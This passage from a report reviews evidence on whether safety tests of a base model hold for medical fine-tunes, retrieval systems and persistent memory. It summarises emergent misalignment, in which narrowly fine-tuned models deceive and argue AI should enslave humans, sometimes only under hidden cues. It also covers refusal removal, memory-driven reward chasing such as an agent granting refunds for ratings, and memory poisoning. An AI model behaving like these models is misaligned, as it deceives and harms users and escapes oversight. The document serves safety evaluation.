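Several teams have compared medical models with their base models. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in Japanese that gradually pushed a model towards unethical medical advice. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 1,100 dangerous medical requests, many phrased as professional questions. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) measured how often a model dropped a correct judgement when a patient contradicted the evidence, for instance by denying alcohol use when laboratory results pointed to it.

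| Study and measure | Base model | Medical fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: safety score from 1 to 10, higher is safer | Qwen3-8B: 5.60 | II-Medical-8B: 4.50 |
| Same measure | Qwen3-32B: 6.40 | II-Medical-32B: 4.85 |
| Li and colleagues: unsafe answers | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: 1.6% | UltraMedical: 61.2% |
| Same measure | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: 1.6% | Another medical fine-tune: 4.8% |
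| Same measure | Llama-3.1-8B, pre-trained only: 59.7% | Aloe-Beta: 23.9% |
| Shen and colleagues: correct judgements reversed | Qwen3-8B: 27.3% | Its medical fine-tune: 50.0% |

Ordinary tests would have missed the last of these, because on clean case descriptions each of the seven models that Shen and colleagues tested picked out an average of at least 92% of the relevant information.

Aloe-Beta is the only model that Li and colleagues count as safer after fine-tuning, and they credit the safety examples in its training data. But it was built on the pre-trained Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had not yet trained to refuse. Aloe-Beta was about 15 times as likely to give an unsafe answer as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version with Meta's safety training, which gave unsafe answers to only 1.6% of the requests. Before relying on a base assessment, customers need to know which version the developer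 assessed, because a derivative of the pre-trained model doesn't inherit refusals that Meta added later.

The largest paired comparison did not find medical models less safe overall. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave models control of a simulated hospital robot and issued 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Of 14 medical models, 7 violated medical ethics less often than their general-purpose counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference well within chance (p = 0.451). UltraMedical, the worst case in the table, was safer than its base model in this test, while the Aloe models were less safe than theirs.

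The different starting points probably explain part of this reversal. Every Llama model in the robot test violated medical ethics in more than 60% of cases, which left plenty of room for improvement. In the test by Li and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was already almost perfect and could hardly improve. Refusing to explain a poison is also a different skill from refusing to push a patient out of bed. A medical fine-tune can therefore pass one medical safety test and fail another.

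Public fine-tunes outside medicine also vary in safety. Han and Takahashi audited seven fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B and found safety scores from 14.2 points below the instruction-trained base to 6.2 points above it. Six of the seven scored below the base. The researchers deliberately included some models meant to be unsafe, so these figures don't show how often public fine-tunes are less safe than their base.

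Adding safety examples to the customer's data is not a dependable remedy, though it may have helped Aloe-Beta. When Paramkusham mixed safety conversations into the training data of small models, harmful compliance rose by 9.6 points on average in the safety-trained ones, and by up to 45 points in individual cases. A second method, which trained the models to prefer safer answers, made little difference. Replay, the standard remedy for catastrophic forgetting, can evidently fail to preserve refusals even when the replayed examples are about safety.

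### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can do broader damage than removing refusals. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe one such effect, which they first reported in 2025 and call emergent misalignment, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The resulting model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, giving malicious advice, acting deceptively and arguing that AI should enslave humans. According to Nature Asia's summary (2026), the model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

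In a control experiment, the requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security course. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al.) reports in its original abstract that this prevented the broad misalignment. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself to cause the misalignment, and the apparent motive behind the code mattered.

One explanation is that the training data work as evidence about who is writing. A model that learns to produce secretly harmful code shifts towards imitating a malicious author, who would give bad advice on other subjects too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this. It reports a pattern in the model's internal activity, shared by four unrelated kinds of harmful training data, that existed before any fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and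 adding it to an untouched model raised them to as much as 45.4%. If this is right, a small adapter can have a broad effect because it only has to strengthen a pattern already in the base model.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is. The researchers reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. A few well-behaved examples seemed to cure it almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the responses. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back. This is a fair reason to doubt that emergent misalignment is a stable change in a model's character. It doesn't do much to reassure customers, though, because a fine-tune's behaviour is hard to predict if it depends on details such as response length.

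The latest follow-up from Betley's group, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), is more worrying for anyone who relies on standard tests. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the training data, misaligned answers rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, the figure was still 22.3%.

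The cue can be unrelated to code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. After further training on up to 10,000 well-behaved conversations, models also passed the standard test but failed when the prompt contained a cue. Dubiński and colleagues found the same hidden misalignment in GPT-4.1 trained on the security-course data, which had seemed safe in the original experiment.

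*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that a clean score on the standard questions can hide other changes too. The researchers trained 104 adapters, one for each pairing of eight models with 13 datasets, and measured eight kinds of behaviour. One adapter scored zero on the standard questions but had shifted by 0.31 on deception. The standard score still had a correlation of 0.84 with the overall shift in behaviour, so it works better for comparing many fine-tunes than for ruling out harmful changes in a single one.

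Repeating the developer's safety tests on a derivative is therefore necessary but not enough. The customer also needs test prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data in subject and format, which the base model's developer could not have written without seeing that data.

### Bounding what customers can reach

A developer can still say something about derivatives that it has never tested. Suppose it trains its own version of the model to be as dangerous as possible and finds that even this version falls short of a danger threshold. A customer with less skill and less money should then fall short too. Let C be a model's dangerous capability, T the threshold, and m* the most capable version that the developer managed to train. If no customer can do better than the developer, then for every derivative m

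C(m) ≤ C(m*) < T

The tests of m* cover every derivative at once, including all 1,023 combinations of ten adapters. This is the strongest case for extending a base model's assessment to its fine-tunes. Buhl and colleagues used the same kind of inability argument in their imaginary safety case.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI used its own training methods to make versions of the larger model that were as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They criticise earlier open-weight assessments for testing only the released version, which an attacker can change. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

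On one set of biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human experts' baseline. An assessment of the released model alone would not have shown that it had this knowledge.

Even so, the fine-tuned versions scored lower overall than o3, an OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" capability level in both fields. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field.

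The bound is reliable only if the developer came close to the true maximum. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short, because their training data were small and incomplete and they gave the model only simple tools. They also did not try further pre-training, which could restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. Like the imaginary safety case, the bound goes out of date, because attackers can use newer and stronger models to produce training examples. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw the weights when that happens.

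The same method gives a correct but useless answer for refusals. A claim about capabilities needs the highest score that any derivative can reach, but a claim about refusals needs the lowest. Wallace and colleagues found that lowest score too, by training a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Because refusals are easier to remove than dangerous skills are to add, a worst-case test can give a reassuring limit on skills but not on refusals.

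Claims about conduct, such as honesty or not working against the user, fail for a similar reason. Anyone can train a model to deceive, so the worst case is known in advance. A hospital needs to know how often its model, trained on its own harmless data, will mislead a patient. That rate could lie anywhere between the base model's rate and the worst case, and the medical comparisons show how wide the range is.

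Someone therefore has to test refusals and conduct on each derivative. Seth and colleagues argue that whoever fine-tuned the model is usually best placed to do this, whatever the law requires of them or of the base model's developer. If customers fine-tune through the developer's own service, the developer can also test every derivative before serving it and limit the data customers train on.

A filter outside the model can also preserve some protection, because fine-tuning the model does not change the filter's weights. Li and colleagues placed Llama Guard in front of OpenBioLLM, a medical model that gave unsafe answers to 61.8% of their dangerous requests, and the rate fell to 0.1%. The filter also blocked roughly 7% of harmless clinical questions, and its bare rejections replaced the model's more useful refusals, which might have directed a patient to help. OpenAI's moderation filter blocked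 far fewer harmless questions but caught only 46% of the dangerous requests. Someone running downloaded weights can leave the filter out.

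## Retrieval updates: new behaviour from new documents

Retraining and fine-tuning are slow ways to update a model with facts that change every week. Many operators instead keep such facts in documents and use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The operator can then update the facts by editing the documents, without changing the weights that the evaluators tested.

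### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a question, software extracts the text of each document and splits it into passages. An embedding model, which is a separate neural network, converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The retrieval index stores these vectors alongside the passages.

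When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector q. The system then compares q with each passage's vector d, often by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (length of q × length of d)

Vectors that point the same way score 1, and those at right angles score 0. The system gives the model the highest-scoring passages, the question and an instruction, such as to answer only from these documents. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind that checks medical device documents against regulatory guidance. The pipeline splits the text into passages of 1,400 characters and gives the model the six that score highest. Some systems score passages by shared keywords instead of vectors, but the later steps are the same.

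Suppose a clinic's assistant gives its model the two top-ranked passages for each question. The clinic has just added one document when a patient asks whether they can eat before a scan.

| Passage | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Eating before a scan: tell us if you have diabetes" | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| "Do not eat for six hours before a scan" (new) | 0.85 | – | 2 |
| "You may eat normally before a scan" | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |

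The old rule drops to third place, so the model never receives it, and the answer changes from yes to no without any change to the weights. The clinic wanted this change. But an advertisement for the clinic's café could also score 0.85 and push out the only passage that answers the question. Because the number of places is fixed, adding one document to the store can prevent the model from receiving another.

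### New documents, new indexes and the live web

An "updated index" can mean any of four changes, and their effects differ in size. The simplest is adding documents. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, 2025) ran 100 queries on an index of about 7,920 documents, added about 1,980 more and ran the queries again. On average, 80% of the original top 50 results remained, in their original order. The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection, so this is roughly the expected result if they were as relevant as the old ones. On the same assumption, a system that gives its model five passages per question would include at least one new passage for about two-thirds of questions (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

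Rebuilding the index can change the results even if the documents stay the same. Comparing a question with every passage is slow in a large store, so many systems use approximate search, which follows shortcuts through the vectors. The software may lay out those shortcuts differently each time it builds the index. When Suzuki rebuilt one widely used index from identical vectors, the results changed for 3 of 33 queries. Operators can avoid these changes. Wang and colleagues got perfectly repeatable results from approximate search under controlled settings, and Suzuki's pipeline instead compares the question with every eligible passage.

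Replacing the embedding model has a much larger effect, because it changes every vector. Wang and colleagues gave three embedding models the same 5,000 documents and used exact search. Any two models shared only 43% to 54% of their top 50 results, and ranked the shared ones quite differently. Switching embedding models without editing any documents can therefore change more of what the language model reads than enlarging the store by a quarter.

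With live web search, the operator has no document store of its own. Website owners edit their pages when they like, search companies adjust their rankings, and no company in the supply chain controls the whole collection. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied how web pages affect a model's safety. They had to save copies of the pages so that every test used the same content, whereas users of a deployed system get whatever is on the web that day.

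### Harmful answers with and without retrieval

Retrieval can make a model less safe, even when the documents come from a reputable source. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama, 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. They used an automated judge to identify unsafe answers. Eight of the models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, with large increases in unsafe answers. The rate for Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the model became vulnerable in all 16 categories of risk, up from 7.

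The paragraphs themselves were mostly harmless. Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer to the question.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no retrieval | With harmless paragraphs | With a harmful answer among the paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
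| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Harmless paragraphs accounted for 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers, because they were much more common. Sometimes the model used harmless material for a harmful purpose, such as when it drew on an article about countering climate change denial to write a speech denying climate change. In other cases it added dangerous details from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. Gemma-7B seems to be an exception only because it was bad at using documents, and it refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the paragraphs.

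The study's two prompts differ in their instructions as well as their documents, so the documents may not be the whole cause. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) suspect that being told to search and summarise draws a model's attention away from whether it should answer. They found the same decline in five models that could search Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% without retrieval and 68% with Wikipedia. A single document was enough to cause most of the decline, and better search made little difference. On 250 harmless prompts, they found no significant change in safety.

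Nawal and colleagues found that even pages warning against a harmful act made harmful answers more likely when the pages were on the same topic as the request. The effect was much smaller on most of the commercial models they tested.

The clearest disagreement comes from Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions, and chose the documents themselves to vary one thing at a time. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly, so a lower share is safer.

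| Model | No documents | One document contains the answer | On topic, without the answer | Random harmless documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

Documents that contained the answer did the most damage. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser had automated judges rate harmfulness instead of accuracy, on-topic documents without the answer made only Qwen2.5-7B clearly more harmful than it was with no documents. Phi-4 rose slightly above its no-document rate, and the other three models stayed at or below theirs. An and colleagues had found that harmless documents made most models less safe, but the two studies used different models, questions and judges, so the effect may well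 occur only in some models.

Tests of a model without retrieval are poor evidence about how the same model behaves with it. The evidence on updating an existing document store is less direct. The most useful experiment here is Indira Saravanan and Fraser's, because it varies what the documents contain. When the store contains nothing dangerous, most of the models tested usually fail to answer dangerous questions. But in many of their refusals, the models said they lacked the information and did not object to the request. Refusals of this kind last only until somebody adds a document that contains the answer.

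### Documents as input or component

Engineers disagree about whether new documents change the assessed artifact. The disagreement is easiest to see in two ways of writing the same system:

y ~ p(y | question and passages, weights)

y ~ p(y | question, weights and store)

The upper line treats the passages as text that the model reads, like the question itself. A new document is then a new input, and the only doubt is whether the tests covered inputs like it. The lower line treats the store as part of the configuration, so each refresh produces a new configuration. For a fixed search method, the question and the store together determine the passages, so both lines give the same probabilities and no experiment can decide between them. They differ in which changes an operator has to account for.

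*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025) takes the input view of an assistant that answers questions about international radio rules. When a new edition of the rules appears, the operator only has to index it, in the paper's words "preserving system validity". Suzuki also counts documents as inputs, and defines the configuration as everything else that can change an output, including the embedding model, the retrieval settings and even the type of processor. People who hold the input view can therefore agree that a new embedding model changes the configuration, so the dispute is only about the documents.

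The argument for calling the store a component is that a document the operator adds can affect every user until someone removes it, whereas a user's question affects only one conversation. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists retrieval resources among the things that can alter clinical behaviour while the main model stays fixed, and concludes that validation must follow the complete deployed configuration. Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, likewise treats the model and the infrastructure that feeds it as one unit of analysis. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, take an intermediate position. They classify retrieval as a change to the model's context, not its weights, but note that a document store persists between sessions and may therefore need change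 control.

A shop's assistant answers questions from a price file that the shop replaces every night. Under the component view, the shop runs 365 configurations a year, and assessing each one would be absurd. The input view works well here because evaluators can test the assistant on many invented price lists, including some with missing items or implausible prices, and the results will apply to future lists. The results stop applying if the file starts to include a different kind of content, such as product descriptions written by outside suppliers.

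**A replaced clinical guideline.** A hospital's assistant answers from treatment guidelines, which medical bodies revise about every three to five years, according to *RAD* (2025), a paper on AI diagnosis. When a guideline changes, some answers that evaluators marked as correct become wrong, so an assistant that follows the new guideline would fail the old test. The earlier score is no longer evidence about the affected questions, so it makes more sense to treat the guideline as a component of the system and test its replacement.

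The hospital must also remove the old edition, as *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) stresses. Two editions of one guideline have similar wording, so both are likely to score highly and reach the model together. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a way to manage this in an assistant for operators of a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the proposal, experts give each document a period of validity and retire or mark procedures that newer ones have replaced. The developers build the index from numbered snapshots of the collection and record every change.

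A model can misuse a correct passage, so expert approval of the new text is not enough. *Offline-First Quantized AI* (2026) compared a maternal-health assistant's answers to 74 questions with and without passages that experts had validated. The passages improved 11 answers and worsened 4; 52 stayed about as good, and 7 were impossible to assess. The study recommends testing any change to retrieval on newly reviewed questions, with attention to danger signs.

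Such tests can take a lot of work. A hospital with 300 guidelines, each revised every four years, would replace 75 a year. To limit the work, Suzuki suggests repeating the search for every test question and running the model again only where the retrieved passages have changed. Searching takes much less computation than running the model. Skipping the other questions is safe only if the same input always produces the same output, which Suzuki achieved with a model on his company's own hardware. But all fourteen commercial deployments he tested gave different answers to at least one request when it was repeated. For those deployments, if neither the passages nor the provider's service has changed, the earlier failure rate should still apply, but individual answers may differ.

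The component view does not work for a system that searches the open web, because nobody can record a version of the whole web. The operator can still record the parts it controls, such as the search tool, the filters and any list of permitted sites. Only the input view can cover the pages themselves, and its ordinary coverage is weak because a sample of today's pages may not resemble next month's. Evaluators can do better by deliberately testing an unfavourable case, as Indira Saravanan and Fraser did when they gave the model the harmful answer. A system that refuses even then will probably still refuse if such a page appears online, although this does not test pages that contain hidden instructions to the model. None of their five models came close to passing, and even the best two answered 41% of the harmful questions correctly. They ran the models without the filters that a commercial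 product might add.

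## Persistent memory: systems that come to differ from user to user

Persistent memory is text saved from earlier sessions, often with one particular user, that software adds to the model's prompt. A retrieval index also supplies text through the prompt, but it usually holds the same documents for all users. The operator's staff don't choose the text saved in memory, and it can keep growing as long as people use the product.

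### Kinds of memory in current products

ChatGPT has two main kinds of memory. One is saved memories, which OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes as separate items that a user asks ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT saves by itself. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 of these entries from 80 users and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them on its own.

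The other kind draws on past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads a user's chat history and writes memories from it. The process also revises these memories as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". OpenAI first released the process in April 2025 and greatly expanded it in June 2026.

Some agents keep notes in files. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) describes OpenClaw, an agent that works inside the user's own computing environment and reads and edits its memory directly as plain text. Opal, an assistant from the software company Optimizely, sorts its files by purpose. According to Optimizely's *Memory overview*, one file holds short facts about the user, others hold broader notes, and a third kind holds a running summary of recent activity that Opal updates by itself.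 Opal keeps "skills", reusable instructions for repeated tasks, separate from memory. OpenClaw's files can mix the two, because a note about how the agent did a job also works as an instruction for doing it again.

Memory can also belong to an agent that many people use. Kindo, which sells AI agents to organisations, keeps each person's chat memory private but shares an agent's memory across all its runs and users.

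| Kind | Who writes it | Who can read it | How it enters a later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved facts (ChatGPT) | The user or ChatGPT | The user, as a list | ChatGPT selects items relevant to the request |
| Past chats (ChatGPT) | A background process | The user, in part, as a summary | ChatGPT selects from memories that the process keeps revising |
| An agent's own files (OpenClaw) | The agent | The user, as plain text | The agent opens the files |
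| Shared memory (Kindo) | The agent, while working with any of its users | Any user of the agent may get it in an answer | The agent recalls it in later runs, whoever is using it |

Personal agents released in 2026 build on these memories. OpenAI's "dots" are assistants that keep working on a user's projects between conversations. They run on the model GPT-6 Astra, have their own computers in the cloud and keep learning from feedback, according to OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). A new dot starts with context from the user's ChatGPT memory and then learns how that user likes to work (OpenAI, *Getting started with your dot*). Two users' dots presumably have the same weights and differ in what they have saved. OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

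### Same weights, different systems

If M(u, t) is the text saved for user u at time t, the system's behaviour is

y ~ p(y | x, M(u, t), rest of the configuration)

Memory makes a system vary between users and over time, even if the weights, filters and standing prompt remain as the evaluators tested them. An evaluation with an empty memory covers the configuration that a new user gets, but that configuration changes as soon as the system saves something. A million people with their own saved memories therefore use about a million configurations, none of them the one tested, and these configurations change from day to day. OpenAI uses memory for hundreds of millions of users.

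None of this proves that the system has become less safe. Most memories are harmless, such as the make of someone's camera. But several experiments have found that the contents of memory affect safety. Evaluators could still treat memory as one more input, as some engineers treat documents, but they can't assume that one assessment covers every user.

### Refusals before and after experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that turns its past attempts into written strategies and consults them on later tasks. Using Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, they ran the agent through three rounds of SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks. They then tested it on RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of requests for harmful code, with and without the strategies in its prompt. In a further test, they added a reminder that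 the memories were for reference only and that the agent must decide independently.

| Condition | Requests refused | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| With strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With strategies and the reminder | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The model's weights were identical in all three conditions. An assessment of the agent without memory would have found an almost perfect refusal rate, but three rounds of ordinary programming work cut that rate by nearly half. The comparison doesn't show why. The strategies may have encouraged the agent to finish every task, or any long text about coding might have had the same effect. A control with equally long but unrelated text would help separate these explanations.

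An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each listing an agent's past actions and the feedback they earned. They gave the histories to seven models along with a new request. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a user with a gunshot wound by offering reassurance and suggesting deep breathing, which had worked well in the history. On average, the models answered unsafely in 71.8% of cases with the histories and in none without them. The reminder lowered the average to 51.4%. Because the researchers composed the histories themselves, these rates measure how strongly misleading memories can affect a model's answers, but not how common such memories are.

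A simulated customer service agent developed a similar fault on its own. Shao and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions after every tenth round. Its safety was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. It had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with good ratings, according to the logs. Ten questions are too few to measure the size of the collapse, but a test at round 50 would have given no warning of it.

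### Fixed questions, growing memory

Al-Tawaha and colleagues studied whether ordinary memories do harm without an attacker or misleading ratings. They ran an email assistant on a mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Failures accumulated both with and without memory because the emails were becoming more sensitive, so counting failures over time can't show whether the memories do harm.

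They therefore kept the questions fixed and changed only the memory. They replayed the first 200 interactions of a simulated office's work, froze the memory and asked 40 questions without saving the answers. Then they did the same with the first 400 interactions, the first 600 and so on. They also asked the same model each question without memory. They attributed a failure to memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something the system had retrieved.

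In a simulated medical practice and a simulated university registrar's office, memory designs that searched widely through old material reached failure rates of about 30% to 50%. A design that favoured recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%, however much history had built up. In one typical failure, an assistant answered a diabetic patient's question with details from another diabetic patient's records. Shuffling the interactions changed how much failure rates rose for some designs but did not stop the rise, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order.

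The percentages exaggerate the everyday risk because the researchers chose questions on which at least one design had already failed in a pilot. Failure rates also rose on randomly chosen questions but were lower, so the trend is better supported than any particular figure.

The researchers then tested OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, on 20 routine programming jobs. The agent's memory contained its own note about a workflow that could expose passwords or other credentials if the agent followed it uncritically. They surrounded that note with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated conversations with developers. In all seven combinations of model and platform they tested, leaks became more common as the harmless text grew, and no agent flagged the problem. GPT-5.4's leak rate levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw, so a result for one model's memory on one platform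 may not hold on another.

Remembered personal facts also affect how models respond. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models for two faults: bringing up a memory where it doesn't belong, and using memories to reinforce a user's biases. The median failure rate was 53% for the first and 97% for the second. Like the 40 histories, these test cases target a known weakness, but a median of 97% still means that at least half the models failed nearly every test of the second kind.

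Attackers can exploit memory too. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) cites research in which malicious content entered memory through ordinary interactions and influenced later sessions. Such an attack can succeed long after the conversation that planted the content, and a filter that checks only the current message will miss it because that message contains nothing suspicious.

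### Rebuilding months of use before release

To test how a system behaves after a year of use, an evaluator must first produce a year's worth of memory. The simulated offices had about 4,000 interactions each, which a person with ten conversations a day would reach in 13 months. Testing after every 200 interactions gives 20 checkpoints. If the evaluator resets the memory and replays the history for each checkpoint, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did, testing one memory design on one simulated history requires replaying 42,000 interactions (200 + 400 + … + 4,000) and judging 1,600 answers.

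A computer can do the replaying quickly, but knowing what to replay is harder. Simulated users may not confide, contradict themselves or change jobs as real people do, and real memories are private. Zannettou found that 28% of the ChatGPT entries contained personal data as defined in European law and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. A developer would need strong safeguards, and probably consent, to use such material in tests.

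The memory software also changes. The same year of chats would have produced a different memory under the 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions of ChatGPT's system, and some users can switch between the old list of items and the newer summary. Testers who use a stored chat history therefore have to process it again with the new software before their results are very informative.

Checking a sample of users' memories can miss many faulty ones. As with repeated requests, if a check of 1,000 users' memories finds no faults, there could still be up to about 3,000 faulty ones among a million. A faulty memory can cause the system to give the same person bad answers repeatedly until someone corrects it, whereas occasional random failures would be spread across everyone's requests.

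Published tests of memory have mostly checked whether it works. OpenAI's account of dreaming describes tests of whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps up with the passage of time, but mentions no test of whether memory changes what ChatGPT refuses to do. The company may have run such tests without describing them there. Evaluators can start testing without a year of data by constructing unfavourable memories, as Shao and colleagues and Pulipaka and colleagues did. This can show that a system resists the bad memories that someone thought of, but it would probably have missed the refund rule, which arose from one lucky rating.

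### Reading, versioning and deleting text

Defenders of memory can reply that saved text is much easier to control than weights. A person can read "refunds earn high ratings" and delete it, but nobody can find the number in a file of weights that makes a model too generous with refunds. An operator can also save a dated copy of the memory before each change. That copy, together with the versions of the other components, records one user's exact configuration, so an investigator can test it after something goes wrong. Emptying the memory should return the user to the configuration the evaluators tested.

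This reply is sound for a short list of facts but becomes weaker as memories get longer, partly because people stop reading them. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling a research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Months later, that line in a memory file was still excluding useful preprints and company papers, without any error message. Anyone who opened the file could have found the rule, but nothing had prompted Illingworth to look. Agents can also write more than people will check. Illingworth mentions an Anthropic experiment in which a model playing Pokémon Red kept 413 memory files.

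Carefully reading the memory wouldn't always reveal a problem. In the OpenClaw experiment, each line of the text that made leaks more common was harmless, so a reviewer would have had no reason to reject any of it. The strategies that weakened SE-Agent's refusals came from legitimate programming tasks. To find effects like these, someone has to run the model with the whole memory and test what it does.

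Summaries can introduce errors. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant that had read two authorised emails, one giving an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other a colleague £25,000. The memory software condensed them to "£15K–£25K for European staff". When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. A reviewer who saw only the summary could not have known that it rested on two individual cases. Qiu calls this kind of error a fidelity failure and distinguishes it from a failure to select the right information.

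ChatGPT users also can't see everything that memory contributes to an answer. OpenAI warns that the memory summary may omit details and that the list of sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it. Users see only a description of M(u, t), and an evaluator would need more than that to reproduce the answer.

Deleting a saved memory takes several steps for a similar reason. The user has to delete both the item and the chat where it first came up, then check the summary, other chats, files and connected apps. Switching memory off leaves the chats in place, and ChatGPT may derive new memories from them if the user switches memory back on. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete the source. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists checking that memories have been deleted, recording where they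 came from and controlling their spread between users among the main gaps in current practice.

Shared memory makes that spread a normal part of the product. If 500 employees use one Kindo agent, something it saves while working with one of them can affect its answers to the other 499, who may not know where it came from. But sharing also makes assessment easier in one respect, because at any given time the operator has one memory to copy and test instead of 500, and can restore an earlier version for everyone.

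A monitor can catch some problems before the model answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that checks the request against the retrieved memories for signs such as a different patient's name. It caught 97% of failures in the medical practice and 98% at the registrar's office, but judging by its published scores, roughly half its alarms were false. An operator could have the model answer without memory whenever the alarm goes off, but this would often withhold harmless and useful memories.

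*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends "minimal, reviewable, and revocable persistence" as the safest default. The failure rate stayed flat in the design that favoured recent material, which supports keeping persistence minimal. Products are moving in the opposite direction. OpenAI increased memory capacity for its paying users in the same release that expanded dreaming.

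## In-context learning and test-time training: changes that end with the session

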